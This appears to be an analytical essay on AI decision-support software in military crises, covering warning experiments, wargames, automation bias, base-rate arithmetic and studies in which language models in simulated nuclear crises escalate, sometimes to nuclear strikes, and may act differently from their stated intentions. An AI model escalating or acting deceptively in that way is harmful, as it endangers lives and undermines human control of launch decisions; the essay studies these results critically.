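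Public evidence for the warning claim is thin. The Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) notes that much of the third experiment is secret. At the briefing, VanHerck gave no example of a real military move that the software had caught days before analysts would have, and no count of false alarms. A scripted scenario can show that commands can share data, but not how often an alert would be right in peacetime. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) reports that the same experiment cut the commander's decision cycle from days to minutes in some instances. Faster analysis gives leaders more time to deliberate only if they don't use the time saved to act sooner.

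Later results from the series mostly concern targeting and planning. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by GAO, the congressional audit agency, reviews twelve of the experiments, which the Pentagon's digital and AI office now runs. US Central Command told the auditors that methods from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. Another experiment let planners see immediately whether supplies would support a proposed operation. Faster targeting lets a commander strike sooner but doesn't by itself give a president longer to negotiate, and the audit reports no measured gain in warning time. It also found that the Pentagon had not shared the lessons widely and had no framework for measuring progress.

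In February 2023 VanHerck said that his command had failed to detect earlier Chinese surveillance balloons, which he called a "domain awareness gap", according to Axios' *Top general says U.S. failed to detect previous Chinese balloons* (2023). Erickson (2023), in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*, counts four such balloons, three of them during the first Trump administration. Those three show the limits of relying on data that the sensors already collect, but they came before the 2021 experiments, so they are not evidence that the new software failed.

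### Keeping several explanations open

On 12 September 2001, the American president's top advisers met in the White House Situation Room after little sleep. The US Army's 2023 planning handbook warns that commanders tend to leave out important guidance as an operation continues, because they are tired and have less time. It also allows a commander who is very short of time to have the staff develop only one plan, a choice often based on intuition. A tired, rushed staff can easily settle on one explanation of what the enemy is doing.

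Software could help commanders keep several explanations for an army's movements in view. Suppose a neighbour's army moves towards the border, and the staff's starting estimate is a 70% chance of an exercise, 25% of a show of force and 5% of an attack. Tanks then arrive by rail. This is almost equally likely under all three explanations (say 90%, 90% and 95%), so the chance of attack stays at about 5%. Next, field hospitals receive fresh blood supplies, which happens in 5% of exercises, 10% of shows of force and 60% of attacks. Multiplying each starting estimate by the figures for both observations, then rescaling to a total of 100%, gives 38% for an exercise, 27% for a show of force and 35% for an attack. The staff would have reason to worry, but the odds would still be almost two to one against an attack. The software could also show which further observation would best distinguish the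 three explanations.

The numbers in this example are invented, and a real staff would struggle to find good ones. The method also fails if the designers leave out the true explanation or if the display shows only the attack figure.

Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises a related argument by Holmes and Wheeler. They think AI's unemotional analysis could help leaders work out an opponent's possible motives. But AI can't feel the fear or trust that partly drives the people it analyses, and Holmes and Wheeler want it to complement human judgement.

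A more detailed proposal aims to strengthen commanders' intuition, an expert's ability to quickly see what matters in a situation. Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers and found that they make key planning decisions through professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Software could support this by comparing many possible plans against terrain, weather and available forces, so that the staff develops only the most promising. It could also draw diagrams that help a commander picture how a situation might unfold. Wearable devices could track heart rate, sleep and reaction time, and warn commanders when they are unfit to make decisions.

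No one has yet shown that any of this makes decisions about war more cautious. Supporters of the proposal concede that officers may defer to the software and lose their own skills, that biased data may skew its advice, and that responsibility for a bad decision may become unclear. Health monitoring could also become surveillance. Software that discards most plans early may even work against the aim of keeping alternatives open, because it could discard the plan that involves waiting. The warning about fatigue avoids this problem because it makes no estimate of the enemy.

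### Mapping how a crisis could unfold

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that forecasting is the wrong test of AI's value. He thinks AI will show leaders more of the ways a crisis could develop, including where escalation might stop. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, likewise wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a crisis could escalate, while humans keep control of launch decisions.

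Keay gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and has it weigh escalation against restraint at each decision. He then runs a scenario, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times under varying conditions. In these simulations, a side tends to use nuclear weapons first when it is about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its state is at risk of collapse. Nuclear use usually stays limited and rarely brings a clear victory. Stalemates, pauses and bargaining are more common.

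Such a map could steady a leader who assumes the first shot must lead to all-out war, or one who expects a limited strike to win. It could also do harm if limited nuclear use appears in so many runs that planners come to treat it as normal.

The hundreds of runs behind the map also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would, because they all use the same model and source material. Keay reports that human tabletop exercises led him to similar conclusions, but he had already built lessons from such exercises into the simulations, which partly explains the agreement. The map is more useful for finding possibilities that a staff has overlooked than for judging how likely each one is.

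### What players did when they knew more about a rival's AI

More accurate information could also remove unfounded fears. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analytic tools reportedly clarified activity at Pakistani bases, reducing the risk that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, tested a narrower question. The experiment gave players no advice from AI and varied only what they knew about a rival's AI.

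CSIS ran two games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players made decisions for Green State, which had promised to defend small Orange State against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers had scripted Purple to escalate whatever the players did. They randomly divided the players into two groups with identical briefings, except that only one group knew how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's.

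In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The groups showed no statistically significant difference in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful those responses were overall. No player relied on military options alone. In the second round, Purple's missiles killed four of Green's military advisers, and in the third, Purple attacked Green's warning radars, satellites and bomber bases. The groups still gave similar ratings of the nuclear risk. The only significant difference between them came in the third round, when the informed group chose limited strikes that left Purple a way out, while the uninformed group chose a heavier conventional attack.

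The CSIS experiment is too small to support its conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. With two groups of about 15 players, a standard test would reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly one standard deviation. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers. The significant result may also be due to chance, because CSIS reports six main comparisons. If these were independent and each used the usual 5% cut-off, at least one would look significant by luck about a quarter of the time.

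The result at least points in the direction supporters would expect, since the players who knew less hit harder. But the informed group had intelligence about the rival, which a better threat score would not necessarily provide. Governments might also get that intelligence by talking to each other.

### How supporters answer the fear of false alarms

In *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing*, a reporter asked whether worried officers with large amounts of new data could create a self-fulfilling prophecy. VanHerck answered "exactly the opposite". He said leaders who learn of a move early can pick up the phone, while those who learn late can only react and may feel forced to escalate. He added that humans still make all the decisions.

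This is a good answer when the first response is low-risk and easy to reverse. A phone call about a false alarm would probably lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation. But VanHerck also mentioned positioning forces, and the other side may mistake that for preparation to attack. Both groups of CSIS players faced a similar problem. They wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors, although they realised Purple's software might misclassify the move.

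Defense Daily also reports another safeguard, a closer look after an alert. A satellite can confirm that the car park is full, but a full car park does not suggest an attack without other signs, such as missiles leaving storage.

CSIS argues that because wars are rare, a program that learns from past events should treat war as unlikely and classify extra surveillance as routine, which it usually is. This holds only if wars are as rare in the training data as they are in reality, and engineers often give rare events extra weight so that a program learns to recognise them. Without that adjustment, a program may raise few false alarms but miss a real attack.

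### When an earlier warning only starts the clock sooner

An early warning is most useful before the enemy has made a final decision, when an offer or a threat can still influence it. A warning this early is also the least certain, because there may not yet be a decision to detect. Its value also depends on how much time it gives. Three extra days may allow a mediator to travel, while ten extra minutes in a missile alert allow another check of the radar but little diplomacy.

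Earlier warning can also reveal an opportunity to strike. Suppose the enemy's aircraft are still parked in the open and will disperse tomorrow. A leader who learns this today has more time to talk, but she also knows that a strike will be less effective if she waits. The table shows how this changes her strike threshold if she can wait for a conclusive check. As in the earlier examples, being struck first counts as a loss of 100.

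| Warning | Cost of striking now | Cost of striking after the check | Chance that an intended attack comes before the check | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, aircraft already dispersed | 80 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Early, aircraft stay in the open | 60 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| Early, aircraft disperse tomorrow | 60 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.73 |

In the last case, the expected loss from waiting against a hostile enemy is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 80, or 82, so the threshold is 60/82. The early warning makes a strike easier to justify than the late warning did, even though it leaves more time for the check. If the aircraft stay in the open, or sit in shelters that a first strike couldn't destroy anyway, the leader loses nothing by using the extra days to talk.

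## The case that training and organisation decide the effect

Some researchers think the effect of decision-support software depends on how an armed force trains its staff, what it orders them to do, whom it allows to object and which mistakes it punishes. In their view, the same program could make one headquarters more likely to strike first and another less likely. Critics and supporters of the software, by contrast, both treat the software itself as the cause.

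An American analyst's report on a Chinese ship's cargo, written with the help of AI, was false. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and began her career as a US Air Force intelligence officer, commented on the report to Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*. She said bad intelligence officers, who don't brief colleagues on the uncertainty in their data and may never ask where it came from, existed long before AI. But AI makes it much easier for such officers to feel confident, she said, while showing much less of where the data comes from.

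If Schneider is right, a headquarters that already makes its analysts show their sources should catch many of these errors, while one that doesn't will get the same poor work, presented more convincingly. Armed forces also cannot assume that people judge well without AI. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) assessed some 2,000 national security officials and found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident".

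### What cheaper prediction leaves to people

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) makes this argument most fully. It starts from the economic idea that when one good gets cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable, as when cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. AI makes prediction cheaper, so it raises the value of good data and human judgement.

Prediction here means filling in missing information from the information at hand, which includes labelling a blurred vehicle as well as forecasting an invasion. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome matters. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* uses the example of a weather forecast. A program can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella.

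A decision to strike first divides in the same way. Prediction gives the probability of an enemy attack, while judgement weighs the consequences of striking or waiting, which determine how high that probability must be to justify a strike. Two leaders who receive the same estimate of 70% can therefore make opposite decisions. A better program might make the estimate more accurate, but it couldn't settle which leader has weighed the consequences correctly. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) describes the highest form of this judgement as deciding what is worth killing and dying for.

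A commander can sometimes make the judgement in advance, by defining exactly when to act. Machines or junior staff can then apply it to many cases. If situations vary too much for that, somebody has to make a fresh judgement about each prediction, and more of those decisions fall to junior people. An earlier paper, Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military work accordingly:

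| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals easy to define in advance** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Goals hard to define in advance** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

A decision to strike first involves both poor data and unclear goals. Past wars make poor training data partly because they are rare, and *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) gives another reason. Two governments that both knew the true balance of power and interests would normally bargain to avoid the losses of a war, so when war breaks out, at least one of them has probably misjudged something. A program that forecasts war therefore has to predict these misjudgements. An enemy who learns what the program looks for can also change its own behaviour or feed the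 program false data. The goals are unclear because ministers, commanders and allies often disagree about what a war is for.

Goldfarb and Lindsay see Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example of organisational failure. They blame Russia's intelligence failures less on its data and analysis than on its leaders' isolation, and think AI might make that problem worse in authoritarian states.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is weakest where it separates prediction from judgement. A CSIS article argues that the line between the two will blur as commanders depend more on AI. It is already blurred in software that ranks plans, because the designers' choice of what to count is a judgement, although the commander may see the ranking as a calculation. Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that a human still made that judgement, but it may have been someone the commander has never met.

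### The people between developer and commander

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, use the term "integrator" for someone who fits an AI system into an existing headquarters, tells the developers what the headquarters staff need, and teaches the staff what the output means. Integrators have to understand both the developers, who usually know little about war or diplomacy, and the politicians and generals who use the system, who often have little technical training.

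Suppose an integrator must set the estimated probability of attack at which the screen alerts the duty officer. She picks 60% because staff complained about too many alerts at lower settings. That is probably too high if the headquarters treats an alert as a reason to look again. But if it treats an alert as the signal to strike, she has in effect set the strike threshold for the whole government, and the head of government may never learn that anyone chose it.

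Müller and colleagues explain that such choices escape notice because nobody has a reason to think about integrators who do their job well, and people tend to blame failures on design faults or user error. Integrators may also have little power. An outside contractor has a reason to keep quiet when a tool can't do what a general wants, because she may lose the contract if she tells him. Senior users often want simplicity, too. In 2003, people trying out American military planning software kept asking for one simple way to enter their instructions and avoided its richer options.

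Testing is also difficult. A company can compare two versions of a screen on thousands of customers, but only a handful of people ever decide whether to go to war, and they leave office. Even a real decision may teach the staff little. Müller and colleagues point out that a preemptive strike based on an AI reading of troop movements is nearly impossible to prove wrong, because nobody can observe what the enemy would have done otherwise. A leader who waits through a false alarm at least sees that no attack came. An organisation is therefore least likely to learn from false alarms that lead to a strike.

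This is a problem for anyone who expects armed forces to improve through experience. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, wants armed forces to judge a system partly by whether feedback and learning improve decisions. For first strikes, most of that feedback would have to come from exercises in which the organisers know what the enemy intended.

Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory training for integrators, regular discussions between them and senior users, minimum standards for the job, and clear documentation. They also want armed forces to treat the integrator's role as a safety-critical post rather than a junior technical one. These precautions are sensible, but the paper doesn't measure their effect on decisions about war.

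### Lost skills and easy agreement

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of use. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an example from aviation. On 1 June 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and, amid many warnings, failed to recognise what was happening. Automation had made stalls rare, so pilots had less practice in dealing with them. An intelligence analyst who always starts from a computer summary could similarly forget how to build an assessment from raw reports, and might discover this only when the software failed in a crisis.

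Experience gives limited protection against over-reliance on automation. Stein (*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, 2026) reviews evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear power and concludes that even very accurate systems lead experts to check less, consider fewer explanations and miss more errors when the automation fails.

Software can also encourage groupthink, in which members of a group stop voicing doubts to preserve agreement. Suppose five advisers each judge correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. If all five instead adopt the answer of one program that is right 70% of the time, their unanimous answer will be right only 70% of the time, though their agreement will probably reassure the leader.

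Supporters of this third view want to teach leaders how incomplete training data can skew a recommendation, and to let them practise with the system before a crisis. Role-playing games could include plausible advice that turns out to be wrong. However, senior officials have little time for courses, and those who attend may leave too confident that they can spot a bad recommendation. Experiments, including one at West Point, test how officers respond to AI recommendations.

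Armed forces can also give people a duty to object. After the official inquiry into the Iraq war criticised groupthink in the British government, the Ministry of Defence issued a handbook in 2018, *The Good Operation*, telling staff that everyone can challenge a plan. In 2022 it set up an office whose work includes red teaming, in which an independent group attacks a plan's assumptions. Staff could use the same methods to test a computer's estimate of how likely an attack is. A red team's place in the organisation affects whether it works, because leaders can easily ignore a team in a remote office, while one too close to them may come to share their assumptions.

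But objections can also increase the pressure to strike. In 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B argued that the CIA was underestimating Soviet military power. The CIA revised its estimates, but several of Team B's claims later proved exaggerated. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office supplied alternative intelligence about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Senator Carl Levin later accused the office of manipulating that intelligence to support the administration's policy. A right to object will reduce the pressure to strike only if people also use it to challenge alarming estimates.

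Incentives influence which objections people make. If an officer's career would survive ten false alarms but not one missed attack, he has good reason to forward every high threat score and question every low one. Training him to understand probability wouldn't change that incentive.

### A biased operator and a standing order

Automation bias is a fault in how a person uses a machine, while a standing order to trust the machine is a decision by the organisation. An operator under such an order may have serious doubts and still have to comply. One way to tell which is causing mistakes is to change the crew. If the mistakes stop, the original crew was probably the cause, but if they continue, the cause more likely lies in the orders, the training or the equipment.

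The American Patriot air-defence system shows how an organisation's rules can produce the bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

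Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and CSET reports that the Army preferred this mode because it was faster. Critics faulted the training for drilling operators by rote instead of having them practise judgement. In some of the incidents, the system was in a mode that required human approval, but the operator's training had encouraged approval, and the operator confirmed the shot on a wrongly identified aircraft.

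The Defense Science Board thought the automatic approach would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only those nine missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistakes amounted to about one for every 20,000 flights, but they were 18% of the eleven engagements. Had there been 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. The automatic approach wasn't the only cause of the mistakes. The board also found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly and that communication between air-defence units was weak.

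Militaries are sometimes right to order people to trust a machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight manual requires this because the computer sets the angle more safely than they can. The Navy can test that over thousands of launches. No government has thousands of enemy attacks on which to test a warning system, so a similar order to trust its estimates would rest on much less evidence.

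CSET also compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which has similar automatic functions but different rules and training. It concludes that rules and training can build automation bias into an organisation, and that efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, although accidents remain possible. This is some of the best evidence for the third view, but the two services also have different missions, so their rules can't explain every difference in results. Aegis crews have also made fatal mistakes, as in the *Vincennes* disaster.

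### Whether speed wears away the checks

Armed forces buy these systems largely to act faster, and every check takes time. Critics therefore expect commanders under pressure to drop the safeguards that the third view relies on. The Army's preference for Patriot's automatic mode supports them, as does the Pentagon's current practice of adopting AI faster than it develops ways to check it. Scharre (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, approves of the Pentagon's focus on speed but says that the processes for making sure the systems are trustworthy "will need to catch up". Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that AI makes human judgement more valuable doesn't answer this objection, because commanders in a hurry may still not use that judgement.

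Kahn replies that armed forces have unusual control over the people who use their systems. They can require tests, rewrite doctrine and make crews train in ways that few private companies could. Some officers also recognise the danger. The Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at West Point, warns that speed without judgement creates strategic risk.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt that AI will make whole organisations faster. They expect it to distribute judgement among more people, who will second-guess one another and sometimes block a decision. This could delay a first strike, but it could also spread responsibility so widely that "everyone is responsible, and no one is". Officials might then manipulate a decision to suit their own department without anyone having to answer for the result.

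Organisations sometimes restore checks. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control. Keating reports that Palantir modified Maven after an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The changes are meant to make the system recheck the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. Both responses followed deaths, and a government that mistakenly struck a nuclear-armed rival might not get the chance to correct its system.

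The more convincing reply is that many checks can be done before a crisis. Months ahead, when an extra day does no harm, a staff can choose the alert level, agree what an alert authorises, and practise challenging a false warning. This preparation would still help a leader who had only ten minutes to decide, provided that nobody had cancelled the exercises to save time.

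## How far a computed estimate of attack can be trusted

Even a well-trained staff can strike a peaceful neighbour if the computed estimate is wrong. How often that happens depends partly on the software and partly on how rarely enemies attack, which better engineering cannot change.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a warning system watches one border and reports once a day. When an attack is coming, it raises the alarm 99% of the time. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of peaceful days. The neighbour attacks on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If the alarm sounds one morning, the chance of attack is about 1%, not 99%.

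In a million days, the neighbour attacks on 100 of them, and the system catches 99 of those attacks. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 days, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real.

Bayes' rule, which the English clergyman Thomas Bayes worked out in the eighteenth century, turns this count into a formula. Let p be the chance of attack before the alarm, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

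chance of attack after an alarm = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The rule is easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of attack by d / f, which here is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become 99 to 9,999, or roughly 1 to 100.

Now suppose the alarm sounds during a crisis, when the leader already thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance of attack. Her odds of 1 to 19 become 99 to 19, a probability of about 84%. If her adviser started from 1 in 100, the same alarm would bring his estimate only to 50%. With a strike threshold of 60%, only the leader would strike, although both trust the system equally.

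Software can also have a bad starting estimate built in. If engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of attack days and peaceful days, it behaves as if attacks happened on half of all days. With the error rates above, it would display a 99% probability of attack after a warning when the true probability in ordinary times is 1%. Engineers can correct this, but they need to know the true base rate of attacks.

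Catching every attack instead of 99% of them would leave the chance of attack after an alarm in ordinary times at about 1%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but to bring that chance up to 60%, the system could raise only one false alarm in about 15,000 peaceful days, or one every 41 years. These figures are for a single border, and software that watches many places would raise more false alarms. If it checked 1,000 car parks a day, in the way General VanHerck described, a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would produce about ten false alarms every day.

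The same arithmetic supports the view that software can steady a leader when no alarm sounds. In the crisis with a 1 in 20 chance of attack, a day without an alarm lowers the chance to about 1 in 1,900. But the size of this drop depends on the detection rate. If the enemy has learned to hide its preparations and the system now catches only half of all attacks, a day without an alarm lowers the chance only to about 1 in 39.

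A crisis can also raise the false-alarm rate, because a frightened neighbour moves troops to defend itself. If the rate rises from 1% to 10%, an alarm raises the leader's estimate of the chance of attack to 34% instead of 84%. She may also count the same evidence twice. If troop movements led her to raise her own estimate to 1 in 20, and the same movements then set off the alarm, she has learned much less from the alarm than the formula assumes.

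### What a second alarm adds

Suppose a second system with the same error rates also raises the alarm. If its mistakes are independent of the first system's, the second alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by another 99. In ordinary times, this raises the chance of attack from 1% to about 50%.

If the second program analyses the same data in the same way, it will always give the same result as the first, whether or not an attack is coming, so its alarm leaves the chance of attack at 1%. Many pairs of programs would fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second repeats half of the first's false alarms because both use images from the same satellite company. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of attack by 0.99 / 0.5, or about 2, and the chance rises from 1% to 2%.

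Warnings from separate sensors aren't necessarily independent. One system might monitor radio traffic while another counts fuel trucks, but a large military exercise would increase both. A leader who hears that two agencies have issued warnings should therefore ask whether one harmless event could explain both.

### Why nobody can check estimates of surprise attack

All these calculations assume that someone knows the system's error rates. For a system that gives probabilities, the equivalent test is calibration, which means that attacks should follow about 80% of the forecasts that give an 80% chance of attack.

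Checking whether a program's stated probabilities are accurate takes many cases. If its 80% forecasts really came true only 60% of the time, at least eight of ten forecasts would still come true about one time in six. To measure the success rate to within five percentage points, the staff would need about 250 such forecasts, and no country has faced enough surprise attacks to provide them.

The base rate is uncertain for the same reason. If the daily chance of attack is 1 in 10,000, a country has a 69% chance of going ten years without one. If it is 1 in 5,000, that chance is still 48%. Ten years without an attack therefore can't show which figure is right, yet the second would double the chance that an alarm in ordinary times is real.

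A well-calibrated system can also fail to be useful. A program that reported a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack every day could be perfectly calibrated without ever distinguishing a dangerous day from a quiet one.

Staffs could add older wars to get more cases, but CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Long columns of trucks might have been a reliable sign of a coming invasion in the 1970s, but they are of little use to an analyst trying to predict an attack that begins with drones.

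Well-calibrated estimates can also suddenly become unreliable when the side being watched changes its behaviour. If a general learns that a rival's software counts the cars outside his headquarters, he can tell his officers to take the bus, and the count will no longer indicate how many of them are at work.

A useful warning can damage the system's record. Suppose the software detects a planned attack, the leader telephones the enemy's capital, and the enemy calls off the attack. The staff will probably record a false alarm. If engineers then adjust the system to avoid similar alarms, they will make it worse at detecting real attacks.

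For these reasons, CSET holds that some uncertainty about what an enemy will do cannot be removed. It suggests that traditional intelligence methods may be more valuable where data on war are scarce, because they can draw on a richer understanding of the situation. But human analysts face the same shortage of cases, so their probabilities are also hard to check.

### Raven Sentry and frequent attacks

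Forecasts of frequent attacks are easier to test. Raven Sentry was an American tool that predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, mainly on district and provincial centres. Colonel Thomas Spahr described it in 2024 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. The tool combined news reports, social media and commercial satellite images with records of earlier attacks, some from the Soviet occupation in the 1980s. Insurgents often returned to the same places at the same time of year, which gave the software a pattern to learn.

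By October 2020 Raven Sentry had reached 70% accuracy, which Spahr compared to the performance of human analysts, though the software worked much faster. According to *The Economist*, this meant that when the tool gave its highest probability of attack, 80–90%, an attack followed 70% of the time. The tool was therefore somewhat overconfident. Because attacks were common, its users could discover this and treat its top rating as 70% from then on.

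The 70% figure doesn't include attacks that came without a high rating, so it can't show how many the tool missed. Readers also need a base rate to judge it against. If insurgents attacked a town in half of all weeks, a forecast that was right 70% of the time would be only modestly better than guessing.

Spahr expected enemies to learn to trick such systems, much as Iraqi insurgents burned tyres to obscure the view from aircraft. A staff facing frequent attacks would notice the resulting drop in accuracy within months, but a government watching for a surprise attack by another state might not notice until the attack came.

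### Payne's nuclear games and the 95% figure

A language model's advice doesn't come from a count of past attacks, so it is even harder to check. Researchers have instead tested whether models tend to escalate by putting them in invented crises. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made military and foreign policy decisions for simulated countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common.

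Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the stated intention. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Payne gave each action a numerical value, which the models couldn't see.

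Accounts of the results apply the 95% figure to different things. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to nuclear threats, but the release also quotes Payne applying it to the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) reported that players deployed at least one such weapon in 95% of games. Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), describes their use in almost all games.

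In 20 of the 21 games (95%), both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. In 20 games (also 95%), at least one side crossed what Payne calls the threshold of tactical use. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

The 95% therefore does refer to use, but Payne's measure of use also includes some threats. It covers every action with a value of at least 450, which is the value of a tactical strike on a military target. Threatening major cities has a value of 850 and giving a final warning 950, so a player could cross the threshold without firing anything. Payne mentions three cases in which a player made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three separate games and nobody later fired a nuclear weapon in any of them, actual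 use occurred in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, which is still very high.

Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and several tactical strikes in the other.

Counting games rather than decisions also makes nuclear use look more routine than it was. An average game had about 31 decisions, and one nuclear strike was enough to count a game among the 95%. If a player had a 10% chance of ordering a nuclear strike at each decision, independently of the others, about 96% of games would include at least one.

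The rules also rewarded escalation. A player generally gained territory by choosing a more forceful action than the opponent, and a lead of five points won the game. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, but a player who made a concession usually lost territory.

One scenario assumed that striking first was right. Players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. A leader who believed this would have a very low strike threshold. Gemini launched a full-scale nuclear attack on the fourth turn of one such game. In another, Claude began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, noting significant gaps in the intelligence about an imminent attack.

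Deadlines seemed to make a large difference to GPT-5.2. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

### How well the models predicted each other

Payne's games also tested how well each model could predict its opponent's next action. The models showed no common bias. Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 55 points on Payne's scale, GPT-5.2 underestimated it by an average of 43, and Claude's average error was close to zero. The critics' case would be stronger if the models had consistently expected too much aggression.

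Claude's predictions fell within 50 points of the opponent's action 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. This margin is generous at the lower end of the scale, where all conventional actions have values between 3 and 100. Comprehensive sanctions count as 30 and a full-scale ground assault as 80, so a prediction of sanctions would be within the margin even if the opponent launched a ground assault.

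The models' predictions were worst when a cautious opponent suddenly changed its behaviour. On turn 19 of one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's frequent failure to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 instead ordered multiple nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into full-scale war. Gemini's prediction fitted GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour, but the approaching deadline had made that behaviour a poor guide. A staff that trusted a model because of its record in quiet periods could make the same mistake.

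### Whether the models or the games cause escalation

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games like Payne's are evidence about language models rather than about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They aren't surprised that the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. The published text that models learn from therefore contains more of the threats than of the doubts.

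This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie acknowledge that it is uncertain. It also doesn't easily account for the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour, since the model had the same training in games with and without deadlines. Payne suspects that a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, made GPT-5.2 restrained until defeat looked certain.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) offer a different explanation. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They gave AI players control of two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, without demonstrations.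 The players used nuclear weapons only when Red was given an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson suggest that the goals of a game may matter more than the character of the model. They ran each version only a few times and say that so few runs can't settle the question. Their players also described moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list, so the goals may not be the only reason their results differ from Payne's. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model and scenario, varying the goals and the way players choose moves.

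The result is only partly reassuring, even if it holds up. Governments in a crisis usually have a goal, and staff who ask a model for advice will probably state it. If giving a model an explicit goal is enough to make it propose nuclear options, an ordinary request for a plan could do so too.

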